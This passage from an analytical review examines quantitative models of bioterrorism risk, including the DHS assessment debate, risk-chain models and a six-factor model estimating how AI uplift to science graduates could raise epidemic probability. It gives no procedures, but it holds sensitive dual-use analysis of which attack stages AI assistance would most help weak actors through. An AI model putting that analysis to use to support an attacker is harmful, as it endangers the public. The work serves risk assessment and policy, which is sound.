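Brown and Cox also describe how a ranking can change the risk it is meant to measure. If attackers learn the ranking and avoid the top-ranked attacks because they expect strong defences there, the ranking becomes inaccurate. If they instead adopt whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, a random ranking would be as accurate as an expert one.

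They propose that the defender list the attack probabilities that are consistent with what attackers might know, rather than look for one correct set, and choose the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss. They also favour making infrastructure more resilient, so that it keeps working or recovers quickly after many kinds of disruption. The drawback of this caution is that some of the money will go on protection against attacks that nobody would have tried.

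Ezell and colleagues had defended probabilistic analysis a year earlier, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Two co-authors, Steve Bennett and Detlof von Winterfeldt, had also been involved with the assessment or its defense: Bennett had managed it at DHS, and von Winterfeldt and Ezell had surveyed experts for the rebuttal. Ezell and colleagues argued that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism risk, and that event trees could be useful alongside decision trees and game theory. In their view, an expert's probability for a terrorist's choice depends on current knowledge, just as a probability for an earthquake does.

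That is true of the expert's belief, but Brown and Cox's point was that an earthquake doesn't respond to what the expert recommends. The two sides disagreed less about the choice of tools than the tone of the exchange suggests, since the committee had also wanted several methods. They disagreed more about whether the 2006 results were fit to use in the meantime. In support of the results, DHS reported that a simpler scoring method had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This is modest support, because two methods can agree if they draw on the same expert judgments.

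### JASON on events that have never happened

Even a better model of the attacker has to be tested. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied this problem for the Department of Defense. *Rare Events* (2009), its report, concluded that nobody can validate a predictive model of a type of event that has not occurred, and that an unvalidated model cannot be relied upon. This applies to decision trees and game theory as much as to event trees. JASON recommended working on smaller, well-defined pieces of the problem that researchers can test. Splitting a risk into factors can help with that, though testing each factor doesn't test their product.

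JASON did think some rare risks could be estimated by extrapolating from smaller events. Seismologists do this with earthquakes, whose frequency falls predictably as their size increases. JASON applied this method to deaths in terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2006 and calculated about a 7 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11, somewhere in the world, within ten years. The calculation assumes that large attacks follow the same pattern as small ones and that the rate of attacks stays constant. A new type of weapon could change the pattern, and data on past attacks would not reflect that change.

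The extrapolation is even harder for bioterrorism because there have been so few small attacks to start from. JASON suggested collecting data on hoaxes, threats and failed attempts, and checking whether they are statistically related to successful small attacks. It warned that groups may exaggerate or conceal what they can do, which would distort the data.

JASON itself used game theory and found that better defences make expert estimates of where an attack will come less useful if both sides value targets the same way. The best defence then lowers the appeal of the most attractive targets until several are equally attractive. The attacker has no reason to prefer one of them, so the defender can't predict which it will choose. Some predictability returns if the two sides value targets differently.

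### What the Department did next

DHS did not withdraw the assessment. It promised in a public statement, *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report on the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. It had already adopted some for the 2008 edition and planned to work on decision-analysis methods in fiscal year 2009. The 2008 edition still gave relative risks, calculated slightly differently. Parnell and colleagues judged that none of its changes would alter the committee's findings.

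DHS then extended the approach to other weapons, as a second presidential directive required, and produced an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism. *National Preparedness*, a 2011 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, distinguished these terrorism risk assessments, which compare many agents, from the department's "material threat assessments". A material threat assessment estimates how many people a plausible, severe attack with a single agent could expose, without modeling the attacker's long chain of decisions.

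In October 2019 DHS combined several efforts into one programme, Probabilistic Analysis for National Threats, Hazards and Risks (PANTHR). *Planning for Surprise Permits DHS Pandemic Pivot* (2020), from the defence and intelligence association AFCEA, describes how some of the programme's researchers turned to studying the new coronavirus a few months later. An official page archived in December 2020, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, still listed the department as the lead agency for the threat and risk assessments that help set federal requirements for medical countermeasures.

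## Many weak actors or a few strong ones: the risk chain model

A well-funded state laboratory is much more likely to complete a biological attack than a lone amateur, but there are far more amateurs. The debate over the government's assessment was mostly about which attack an adversary would choose. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked instead which kind of adversary would probably be responsible if an attack occurred. Their answer depends largely on how many steps the attack takes.

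The risk chain model has N steps leading from an actor's intent to a biological event, and the actor has to pass all of them. Actors differ in "power", which is roughly their skill, money and equipment combined. Power follows a power law, as city sizes do, so there are many weak actors and a few strong ones, and the number of actors falls by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in power. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs through a middle range and levels off near 1.

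### The equations

Several formulas fit that description. One convenient set is:

number of actors with power of at least x = A / xᵃ

chance of passing one step, s(x) = 1 / (1 + (c/x)ᵏ)

chance of passing all N steps = s(x)ᴺ

The parameter A sets the size of the population, and a sets how quickly the number of actors falls as power increases. An actor with power c has an even chance of passing a step. The parameter k sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with power, along a curve that is S-shaped when power is plotted on a logarithmic scale. For an actor of a given power, the steps are independent, so the chance of passing all of them is the product of the chances of passing each one.

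Suppose there are 11,111 actors in five groups, each ten times as powerful as the one before and a tenth as large. Let c be 100 and k be 1, and let each actor attempt one attack. The last five columns show each group's share of the successful attacks. All the numbers are invented.

| Power | Actors | Chance of passing one step | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
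| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 40% | 2% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 36% | 19% | 3% | <1% | <1% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 20% | 57% | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 91% | 4% | 19% | 35% | 60% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | <1% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| Expected successes | | | 250 | 43 | 22 | 10 | 5 |

With one step, the two weakest groups account for about three-quarters of the successes, but with ten steps, the eleven strongest actors account for 98 percent.

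### Why the number of steps matters

An actor with power 10 is about nine times as likely to pass a step as an actor with power 1, but there are only a tenth as many such actors. If an attack takes one step, the weaker group therefore has slightly more expected successes. If it takes two, each stronger actor is about 84 times as likely to succeed, so the stronger group has far more. Each further step multiplies this advantage again, while the number of actors in each group stays the same.

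More generally, for actors well below c, the chance of passing N steps grows roughly as x to the power kN, and the number of actors falls as x to the power a. Stronger groups produce more of the successes when kN is greater than a. Removing steps lowers kN and can quickly bring it below a, in which case weaker groups produce more.

The effect fades near the top of the S-curve, where more power hardly improves the odds. In the example, the ten actors with power 1,000 overtake the hundred with power 100 once there are four steps, but the single strongest actor overtakes those ten only once there are 27. The most likely perpetrator is therefore strong but not necessarily the strongest. If power varied smoothly instead of in five groups, the peak would be at a power of 100 × (N − 1) for an attack with N steps, or 900 for ten steps. An actor with that much power has a 90 percent chance of passing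 each step but only a 35 percent chance of passing all ten.

Multiplying averages across such a mixed population badly understates the risk, as it did in the earlier example of 100 groups. The average actor here has a 2.25 percent chance of passing a step. Using that average for all five steps gives 0.00006 expected successes, when the correct number is 10.

### What AI could change

An AI tool could take over a step entirely, or it could make each step easier, which shifts the S-curve towards weaker actors. It could also make strong actors stronger. The table starts from the five-step chain and shows the expected number of successes if every actor tries once.

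| Change | Successes, power 100 or less | Successes, power 1,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| One step removed | 6.3 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| Three steps removed | 34.2 | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| Half the power needed at every step | 13.3 | 8.8 | 22.1 |
| Eleven strongest actors become ten times stronger | 3.1 | 10.5 | 13.6 |

Removing a step helps weak actors most, because they were likely to fail it. It makes an actor with power 10 eleven times as likely to succeed, and an actor with power 1,000 only 1.1 times as likely. The effect also grows as the chain gets shorter. Going from five steps to four raises total successes by 37 percent, and going from two to one raises them almost sixfold. A developer who saw little change after AI took over the first step could therefore badly underestimate the effect of AI taking over the fourth.

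The number of capable actors changes in the same way. Suppose an actor counts as capable if it has at least an even chance of completing the whole chain. It then needs a power of about 673 for a chain of five steps, 529 for four, 241 for two and 100 for one. If a is 1, the number of capable actors is inversely proportional to the power required, so shortening the chain from five steps to one multiplies that number by almost seven.

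The value of a determines whether a shift in the S-curve enlarges the pool more than proportionally. If every step takes half as much power as before, the number of capable actors doubles when a is 1 and quadruples when a is 2. When the population thins out more sharply towards the top, more people are just below the old threshold. But no statistical office measures "power" in this sense, so the value of a is a guess.

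Strengthening the strongest actors has a limited effect on the number of successes, since eleven actors who try once each can't succeed more than eleven times. It could matter more by raising the death toll of each attack, which the risk chain leaves out. Suppose every successful attack kills the same number of people, and then a design tool doubles the toll for the eleven strongest actors only. Expected deaths rise by 70 percent if the attack takes five steps, but by only 4 percent if it takes one, because weaker actors then account for most of the successes. A tool that makes the strongest actors' attacks deadlier is therefore most worrying when an attack takes many steps, and tools that remove steps shift the concern towards weaker actors.

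AI might also let actors who are already capable try more often. That would raise every group's successes by the same proportion and leave the shares in the table unchanged. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which describes models of cyberattacks, separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each one makes, because otherwise an analyst can't tell new attackers from existing ones who attack more often.

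### Who would want to

The calculations so far assume that every actor tries once. In reality, very few people want to cause a mass-casualty attack. A larger pool of capable actors is usually considered worrying because it may contain one of them. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts that disputes high estimates of existential risk. He said that as the technology spreads, the pool of people able to use it could grow thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely to include someone with a very rare wish to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

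If a share q of people have that wish and M people are capable, the chance that at least one capable person has it is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴹ

With q at one in a million, the chance is about 1 percent for a pool of 10,000 people and 63 percent for a pool of a million. While the chance is small, it grows in proportion to the pool. It then levels off, though the expected number of such people keeps rising.

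The formula assumes that newcomers to the pool are as likely to be malicious as the people already in it. This could understate or overstate the risk. Years of training might weed out some dangerous people, in which case the newcomers AI lets in would be more likely to be malicious. Or the few malicious people might already be unusually determined to acquire the skills, in which case the newcomers would add less risk than the formula predicts.

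Motive can also overturn the result that strong actors account for most successes. Suppose the eleven strongest actors in the five-step example are states or their laboratories, and they attempt attacks one hundredth as often as everyone else. Their share of the successes falls from 70 percent to about 2 percent, even though the number of steps and everyone's abilities stay the same.

The category of "strong actors" also obscures the risk of accidents. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* considers it unlikely that a state would intentionally deploy a catastrophic biological weapon, and attributes more than 80 percent of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. The essay assigns most of the overall risk to non-state attackers, arguing that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available, but it bases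 this breakdown on "vibes and heuristics". Sandberg and Nelson's chain can't settle how the risk divides between strong and weak actors because it starts from intent. An analyst has to supply a separate attempt rate for each level of power from outside the model.

### Pairing each scenario with an AI-assisted twin

In 2024, Walsh used a risk chain to compare the same attack scenario with and without AI, rather than to compare actors as Sandberg and Nelson had. Each scenario is a triplet (Sᵢ, Pᵢ, Cᵢ) of the attack's description, probability and consequence. A second triplet (Sₐᵢ, Pₐᵢ, Cₐᵢ) represents the same attack with AI. AI's contribution is again the difference between the two in probability times consequence. The analyst compares the two versions at each of five stages, from idea to delivery.

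At a single stage, a pair of twins has four possible outcomes. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both twins succeed in 20, only the twin with AI succeeds in 12, only the twin without AI succeeds in 4, and both fail in 64. The success rate is then 32 percent with AI and 24 percent without. The gap of 8 points is 12 minus 4, because only pairs in which one twin succeeds and the other fails contribute to it. An analyst who counted only the people AI helped would miss the four cases where it made things worse, perhaps by giving a confident wrong answer.

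Where numbers are lacking, Walsh suggests rating the chance of success at each stage as low, medium or high. In his illustration, an unskilled actor has a high chance of forming the idea, a low chance at each of the next three stages and a medium chance at delivery. AI that helps with the first stage can then raise the overall probability only a little, so he would examine the middle stages more closely.

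A fair comparison also has to count the time spent developing the AI method. Walsh cites a machine-learning method for improving antibodies that did nearly 29 times better than a conventional method, but took more than a year to build. The conventional method might have gone through many more rounds in that year, but nobody ran those extra rounds. The researchers also tested their approach on two very similar tasks, and the version that did best on one did worst on the other. One impressive result is therefore weak evidence that AI changes a stage probability in general.

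In June 2024, Walsh judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step, so he gave both twins the same steps. If a tool does take over a step, the AI-assisted twin has a shorter chain, and weak actors gain far more than they would from a small rise in one stage probability. The pairing can also miss growth in the actor pool. An amateur with almost no chance of success before AI may not appear in the baseline scenarios, so the analyst has to add that scenario with a baseline probability near zero.

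### If one step is much harder than the rest

The examples so far have used equally hard steps. Sandberg and Nelson also considered unequal steps and found that the hardest one is the main limit on actors. In 2023, Michael Montague, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that biology has one especially hard step late in the chain. He estimates that it is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and concludes that only actors who are both malicious and well funded could produce a new biological agent with global consequences.

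Sandberg and Nelson found that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, and that weaker actors become the most likely as the number of steps falls. Montague instead reports that they found weak actors, as a class, to pose most of the danger. His conclusion is therefore closer to theirs than he suggests. He also acknowledges that they had allowed for one dominant step, so his disagreement with them is about the biology, not the mathematics.

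Suppose one step in the five-step example needs a hundred times as much power as the others, so that an actor needs a power of 10,000 for an even chance of completing it. Expected successes drop from 10.3 to 1.2, and the eleven strongest actors account for 95 percent of them.

If AI makes the other four steps certain and leaves the hard one unchanged, expected successes rise to 4.4 with k at 1, and the three weaker groups account for 68 percent of them. This contradicts Montague's argument, which implies that weak actors should still be shut out. Members of each weaker group are roughly ten times less likely to pass the hard step than members of the group above, but there are ten times as many of them, so the two effects cancel. If the S-curve for the hard step is steeper, with k at 2, expected successes are 0.6 and the weaker groups account for less than 2 percent.

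So a hard step excludes weak actors only if their chance of passing it falls faster than their numbers grow. Montague gives a reason to expect this. He argues that developers of any technology go through repeated rounds of design and testing, and would have to pass the hard step again after each change. These repeated passes act like extra steps in the chain, which favours strong actors. They also make accidental development very unlikely, since redesigning something takes intent. He expects nearly all actors who skip the step to fail.

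Montague presents this argument as theory in the absence of data, and he doesn't derive the figure of tens of thousands to tens of millions from measurements. The argument also covers only new agents that could cause a global catastrophe. He considers attacks with known agents less dangerous because defenders already understand those agents. Such attacks could still kill many people, though, and the chain may have no comparable obstacle for them.

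Montague thinks AI will not remove the hard step, because that step is limited by a lack of data about the outside world, not by computing power. AI and biotechnology may make the earlier steps easier, but the difficulty of those steps can't fall below zero, whereas he sees no obvious upper limit to what the same technologies could do for defenders. He therefore expects the balance to move towards defence over time. Even if he is right about the long run, there could be a dangerous period first if attackers adopt the tools faster than public health agencies do.

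Even Montague worries less about states than about ideologically motivated groups large enough to fund the work and small enough to escape notice. He thinks states mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to wage war. He would put less effort into restricting access to biotechnology and more into intelligence work to detect these ideological groups. The essay that placed most of the risk with non-state attackers also recommends more intelligence work, but alongside safeguards on AI and other measures that keep poorly resourced people from getting dangerous capabilities. If Montague is wrong about the hard step, following his advice would remove some of the barriers that weak actors still face.

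## A six-factor model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, set out to estimate how many real people could carry out an attack and how many of them would try, which Sandberg and Nelson had not done. AI companies test whether their systems help people with biology, and he wanted to know what a given test result means for the risk of an attack. If a test showed that an AI system enabled 10 percentage points more science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, he estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic would rise from about 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. That result alone would raise the probability in his model only to about 0.5 percent, and the rest of the increase comes from further assumptions.

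The scenario is deliberately limited to attacks by one to five people who do not take orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. They must make a contagious virus themselves and release it on purpose, and the resulting epidemic must cause more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on weapons, and the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, which did not involve a contagious disease.

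Righetti chose to model epidemics because other biological attacks could not easily cause comparable harm. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would take ten attacks a year that each killed 100 people, and he expects societies to strengthen their defences after the first few. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least capable today, so AI has more room to make a difference.

### The six factors

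The model multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment.
- L is the chance that one of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with no interference from the police.
- O is the chance that someone who could do that would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory and avoid detection.
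- R is the attempt rate.
- E is the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people.
- D is the average number of deaths in an epidemic that passes that mark.

The product of A, L and O is the number of capable actors. Righetti calculates it separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called "science graduates" here), and everyone else. He gives each group its own attempt rate, then adds up the results. This avoids the error of multiplying averages across a mixed population, although people within each group still differ widely. Education is only a proxy for ability, and he notes that an analyst could instead divide people by wealth or initiative.

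To estimate the number of actors, Righetti starts with the roughly 435,000 science degrees that American universities award each year. A working life covers about 45 years, but he counts only 25 years of graduates because fewer people took these degrees in the past and some older graduates have lost relevant skills. He assumes that 60 percent could afford the equipment and that the world has 3.5 times as many such people as the United States. The product is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. The same method gives about 100,000 biologists with doctorates, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing the figure with unpublished estimates. It also gives 200 million other people.

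### How perseverance feeds laboratory success

Few people would make a virus at the first attempt, so their chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Righetti starts with people who have already put in a month of work and assumes that the number still trying halves each time the duration doubles:

share still trying after t months = 1 / t

About a third would last three months, 8 percent a year and 4 percent two years. He is unsure how fast people give up, so he uses a range of 35 to 70 percent for the share who remain after each doubling of time.

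Righetti compared this curve with several kinds of evidence. The researcher Rose Hadshar examined 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and judged that at least 46 percent had lasted three months and at least 23 percent a year. Those figures are higher than the curve's, but such records rarely include people who quit after a few weeks, which biases the figures upward. Arrests also cut some plots short, which biases them downward. As a rough check, Righetti also looked at how quickly people abandon diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions.

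Righetti also relied on a survey he had helped run. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The typical respondent expected 5 to 8 percent of attackers to last a year, depending on which of Righetti's tables one uses.

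The overall laboratory success rate averages over people who stop at different times. The survey's median chances of success for a science graduate were 0.8 percent after three months, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. The table combines these chances with the perseverance curve and assigns no chance of success to people who stop within three months.

| Time before stopping | Share of attackers | Chance of success | Contribution to overall rate |
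|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| All | 100% | | about 1% |

The 8 percent who last a year account for more than half of the successes (63 percent by Righetti's own calculation). If AI guaranteed success to everyone in that group but helped nobody else, the overall success rate would rise to only about 8 percent. To reach the 11 percent in his AI scenario, AI would also have to help people who give up sooner, which would require speeding up the work considerably.

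The scenario starts from a three-month trial in which AI raises graduates' success rate by 10 percentage points, and Righetti adds all ten points to the attackers' success rate. But on his curve, only a third of attackers continue for three months. If the gain applied only to them, the average success rate across all attackers would rise by about three points. The rise could be larger, since people who continued longer might gain more than ten points, and a helpful AI system might persuade more attackers to continue.

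### Evidence on laboratory success

Righetti chose success rates of 20 percent for biologists with doctorates and 1 percent for science graduates. When he wrote, he knew of no public experiment that measured how well non-experts did such laboratory work. The only explicit published estimate he found came from Rose and colleagues (2024), who asked 12 experts. Their ranges were 55 to 75 percent for highly skilled people and 0 to 5 percent for novices. The survey implied about 11 percent for biologists and 1 percent for graduates, so the two sources differ most on the specialists.

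He also estimated the chance of success using error rates from other skilled work. Surgeons make a serious error in about 3 percent of operations. If a procedure had 14 difficult steps and each failed that often, 65 percent of attempts would succeed. Error rates from industrial safety research gave success rates of 13 percent for experts and 0.02 percent for novices. These calculations mainly show how much the success rate of a long procedure depends on the assumed error rate at each step. They also treat the steps as independent, which probably understates success.

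The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. Much of this disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and can't easily write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge its importance, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a mentor, but we can't estimate a success rate from it without knowing how many others tried and failed. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to work with living cells.

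### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Righetti used data on terrorism and other crimes to estimate the chance of operational success. A database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons includes 48 cases of individuals seeking biological agents or toxins, 10 of whom succeeded. He took his lower limit on the success rate from post-war plots against American presidents, 2 of 32 of which injured their target, and his upper limit from elaborate heists, 18 of 23 of which succeeded.

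He concluded that about 20 percent of novices in general would overcome these obstacles. He then raised the estimate because the model applies it only to novices who could already make the virus, and they are probably unusually capable or determined. This is the same dependence between stages as in the earlier example of 100 groups. The adjustment would be unnecessary if laboratory success were mostly luck.

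The report gives the adjusted rate for novices as 50 percent in the text, 33 percent in the summary table, and 26 percent in the detailed tables. The summary and results tables also label this row as the share of people whom the authorities would catch or otherwise stop, although the model uses it as the share who succeed. For biologists, the row gives 67 percent. If that were the share who failed, the group would contain about 10,000 capable actors, but another table gives 22,000.

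The calculations below use 26 percent because it comes closest to reproducing the published results. Using 50 percent would raise the baseline risk by about a quarter and the risk in the AI scenario by more than 70 percent, because novices account for a much larger share of the risk in that scenario.

### Why the attempt rate is the weakest input

Righetti calls the attempt rate the "radicalisation rate". He defines it as the share of people who, in a given year, put at least a month of work into making a virus that could cause an epidemic. In his tables, the rate is 0.3 per million for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 per million for science graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else.

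No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so he had to infer these rates from other behaviour. Of the 48 individuals in the weapons database, 13 sought biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. About half of those whose education is on record had at least a bachelor's degree. Six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years is about 0.01 cases per million graduates a year. Some of those people would not have wanted an epidemic, and other plots probably never came to light, but he assumed that these errors roughly cancel.

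The report also uses plots to assassinate American presidents as a comparison. Its appendix counts 32 since the Second World War and assumes an average adult population of 175 million, which works out at one plot per 400 million people a year, or 0.0025 per million. The main table instead gives 32 plots per 400 million people a year and rounds this to 0.1 per million. This appears to be a mistake that makes the rate about 30 times too high.

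Righetti also estimated how many Americans hold beliefs that might justify causing an epidemic, partly by comparing the sizes of online forums. He multiplied this by the share of other extremists who act on their views and the share of those who might choose an epidemic. His median estimate was one attempt in the United States every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million adults a year. But the survey responses for graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million. He thought some respondents had misunderstood the question, and he treated the survey as an upper limit.

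The appendix's resulting estimate of the rate for a non-specialist is about one in a billion, or 0.001 per million. The rate for graduates in the results tables is 30 times higher.

Multiplying the tables' rates by the size of each group gives 0.045 attempts a year by biologists, 0.6 by graduates and 2 by everyone else, or roughly 80 attempts in 30 years. The database has only 13 cases, even though it includes agents that can't cause an epidemic. Many people who gave up after a month would leave no public trace, and some experts told Righetti that, for one toxin, the true number of Americans with hostile intentions was more than 30 times the official count. The tables' rates could therefore be right, but only if the public record misses most attempts.

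The evidence on laboratory success is also thin. Researchers can improve it by running trials, but they can't use trials to find out how many people would try to kill thousands of others. Righetti expects this factor to be harder to estimate than the rest, though government agencies may have private information that helps. The rate of attempts may also change quickly, because attacks and media coverage can inspire imitators.

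He gave biologists a higher rate because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed if they try. Someone who expects a 20 percent chance of success after three months has more reason to start than someone who expects a 1 percent chance after a year. That reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't imply a ratio of exactly ten to one between biologists and graduates.

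### The baseline calculation

Righetti estimated the chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three judgments. He put a 40 percent chance on at least one known virus design being able to cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance on the attacker choosing such a design, and an 80 percent chance on the virus then spreading. The product is 16 percent, which he rounded up to 20. He withheld much of the reasoning as too sensitive to publish, so most readers can't check it. The 40 percent applies to all three groups of attackers, so if no known design would work, the risk from every group falls to almost nothing.

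| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| Capable actors | 20,100 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,100 |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
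| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Share of the risk | 74% | 19% | 6% | |

Righetti's own total is 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent credible interval of 0.02 to 1.4 percent. He reports 89,000 capable actors, fewer than the 124,100 here. Part of the gap comes from another inconsistency: the laboratory success rate for other people is 0.1 percent in his results tables but 0.05 percent in the table that derives it. With the lower rate, the number of capable actors falls to about 98,000 and the annual chance hardly changes.

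Biologists make up about a sixth of the capable actors in the table but account for three-quarters of the baseline risk, because the model assumes that they are at least ten times as likely as the others to attempt an attack.

Righetti puts the average toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million, mainly from data on natural pandemics, and reports 2,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying 0.15 percent by 2.5 million gives 3,750. The figures probably differ because he reports the median of his simulated results, and rare, very large epidemics pull the average above the median. So the 2,000 is not strictly an expected value.

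### AI that helps science graduates

The main scenario assumes that AI has passed two tests. The first is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates with AI spend two weeks writing an attack plan, and a panel chosen by American national security officials gives the plans an average score of 7 out of 9. Teams of three with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier study. The scenario includes no new safeguards, because Righetti wanted to show how much they would help.

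He raised the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1 to 11 percent. He doubled the rate for biologists, reasoning that a system able to help graduates would probably help specialists too, and raised the rate for other people tenfold. He also doubled the attempt rates of both non-specialist groups, since more people might try if they thought they would succeed.

He left operational success unchanged, even though the second test is about planning. AI would help with planning, but it would also help less capable people get through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to fail afterwards. He assumed these effects roughly cancel.

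| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| Capable actors | 40,200 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,132,200 |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.14% |
| Share of the risk | 21% | 60% | 18% | |

Righetti's simulations give 981,000 capable actors and an annual chance of about 1.05 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Valuing each of the 12,000 additional deaths at $8.75 million, he puts the harm at roughly $100 billion a year.

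The number of capable actors rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because nearly all the newly capable actors belong to groups that rarely attempt attacks. Non-specialists still come to account for most of the risk. Biologists' share falls from 74 to 21 percent, although the risk they pose doubles, and graduates' share rises from 19 to 60 percent.

### What produces the sevenfold rise

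Making the changes one at a time shows how much of the result depends on the laboratory trial.

| Change, added to those above | Annual chance of an epidemic | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% | 1 |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 2.9 |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% | 3.7 |
| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% | 4.2 |
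| Both non-specialist groups try twice as often | 1.14% | 7.0 |

If attempt rates stay fixed, the risk rises about fourfold. Assuming non-specialists also try twice as often, it rises sevenfold. At today's ability levels, doubling their attempt rate would raise the risk by only a quarter, because few non-specialists could succeed.

The trial would directly support only the graduates' gain, which almost triples the risk. Trials with biologists and with people without a science degree could test the next two changes. The doubling of attempts would remain a guess. Righetti plausibly argues that easier attacks attract more attackers, but the increase could as easily be 10 percent or tenfold.

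Two of the problems described earlier also affect the result. If attackers drop out as the perseverance curve predicts, graduates gain three percentage points instead of ten, and the annual chance in the full scenario falls from 1.14 to about 0.7 percent. If the attempt rate for both non-specialist groups starts at the appendix's one in a billion and then doubles, the annual chance is 0.12 percent in the baseline and 0.28 percent in the full scenario. AI would then slightly more than double the risk, and specialists would still account for most of it.

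### AI that also helps find a more dangerous virus

In a second scenario, AI also helps with choosing or discovering the virus. Experts working with AI produce a design that most judges on a panel think could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti leaves the number of capable actors at 981,000, but raises the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20 to 30 percent and the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

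He reports a 1.3 percent annual chance of an epidemic and 52,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying the single values gives about 1.7 percent instead, probably because the middle of the distribution he used for the 30 percent figure is nearer 25 percent. The chance of an epidemic is only about a quarter higher than in the first AI scenario, but expected deaths are nearly four times as high, so most of the added harm comes from deadlier epidemics.

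Nobody could safely test whether the design would spread among people, so the evidence is the panel's opinion, which is weaker than a laboratory trial. The scenario also assumes that the design reaches lone attackers. An AI system might help a professional team discover something that a graduate working alone could neither find nor make.

### Do lone attackers get too much attention?

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI safety work concentrates too heavily on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist", leaving states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. Rebecca Hersman formerly directed the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson co-wrote the risk chain paper. They add that tests involving pandemic viruses are a poor guide to whether AI helps with chemical weapons, explosives or biological agents that don't spread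 between people, because the technical steps differ.

They were criticising the field as a whole, and Righetti had already answered part of the criticism in his report. He limited its scope to examine one kind of attack in depth, and wrote that state programmes and well-resourced groups need separate analyses. He also suggested treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with the same capabilities, because other attackers would add to that risk.

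This is a reasonable defence of the report, but the estimate is a lower bound only if it is right for lone attackers. If the attempt rates are 30 times too high, the estimate could exceed the true risk from all attackers combined. The narrow scope also doesn't justify using the model as a company's only safety test, because a system might give graduates little help with a virus and still be useful to an organised group working on something else.

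There are arguments for putting non-state attackers first. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, judged that states were unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term because such weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, whereas lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had a record of trying. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, CSIS expects AI to reinforce an existing trend towards violence by lone actors. But that trend covers all kinds of violence, and lone attackers who use guns may have no interest in biological weapons.

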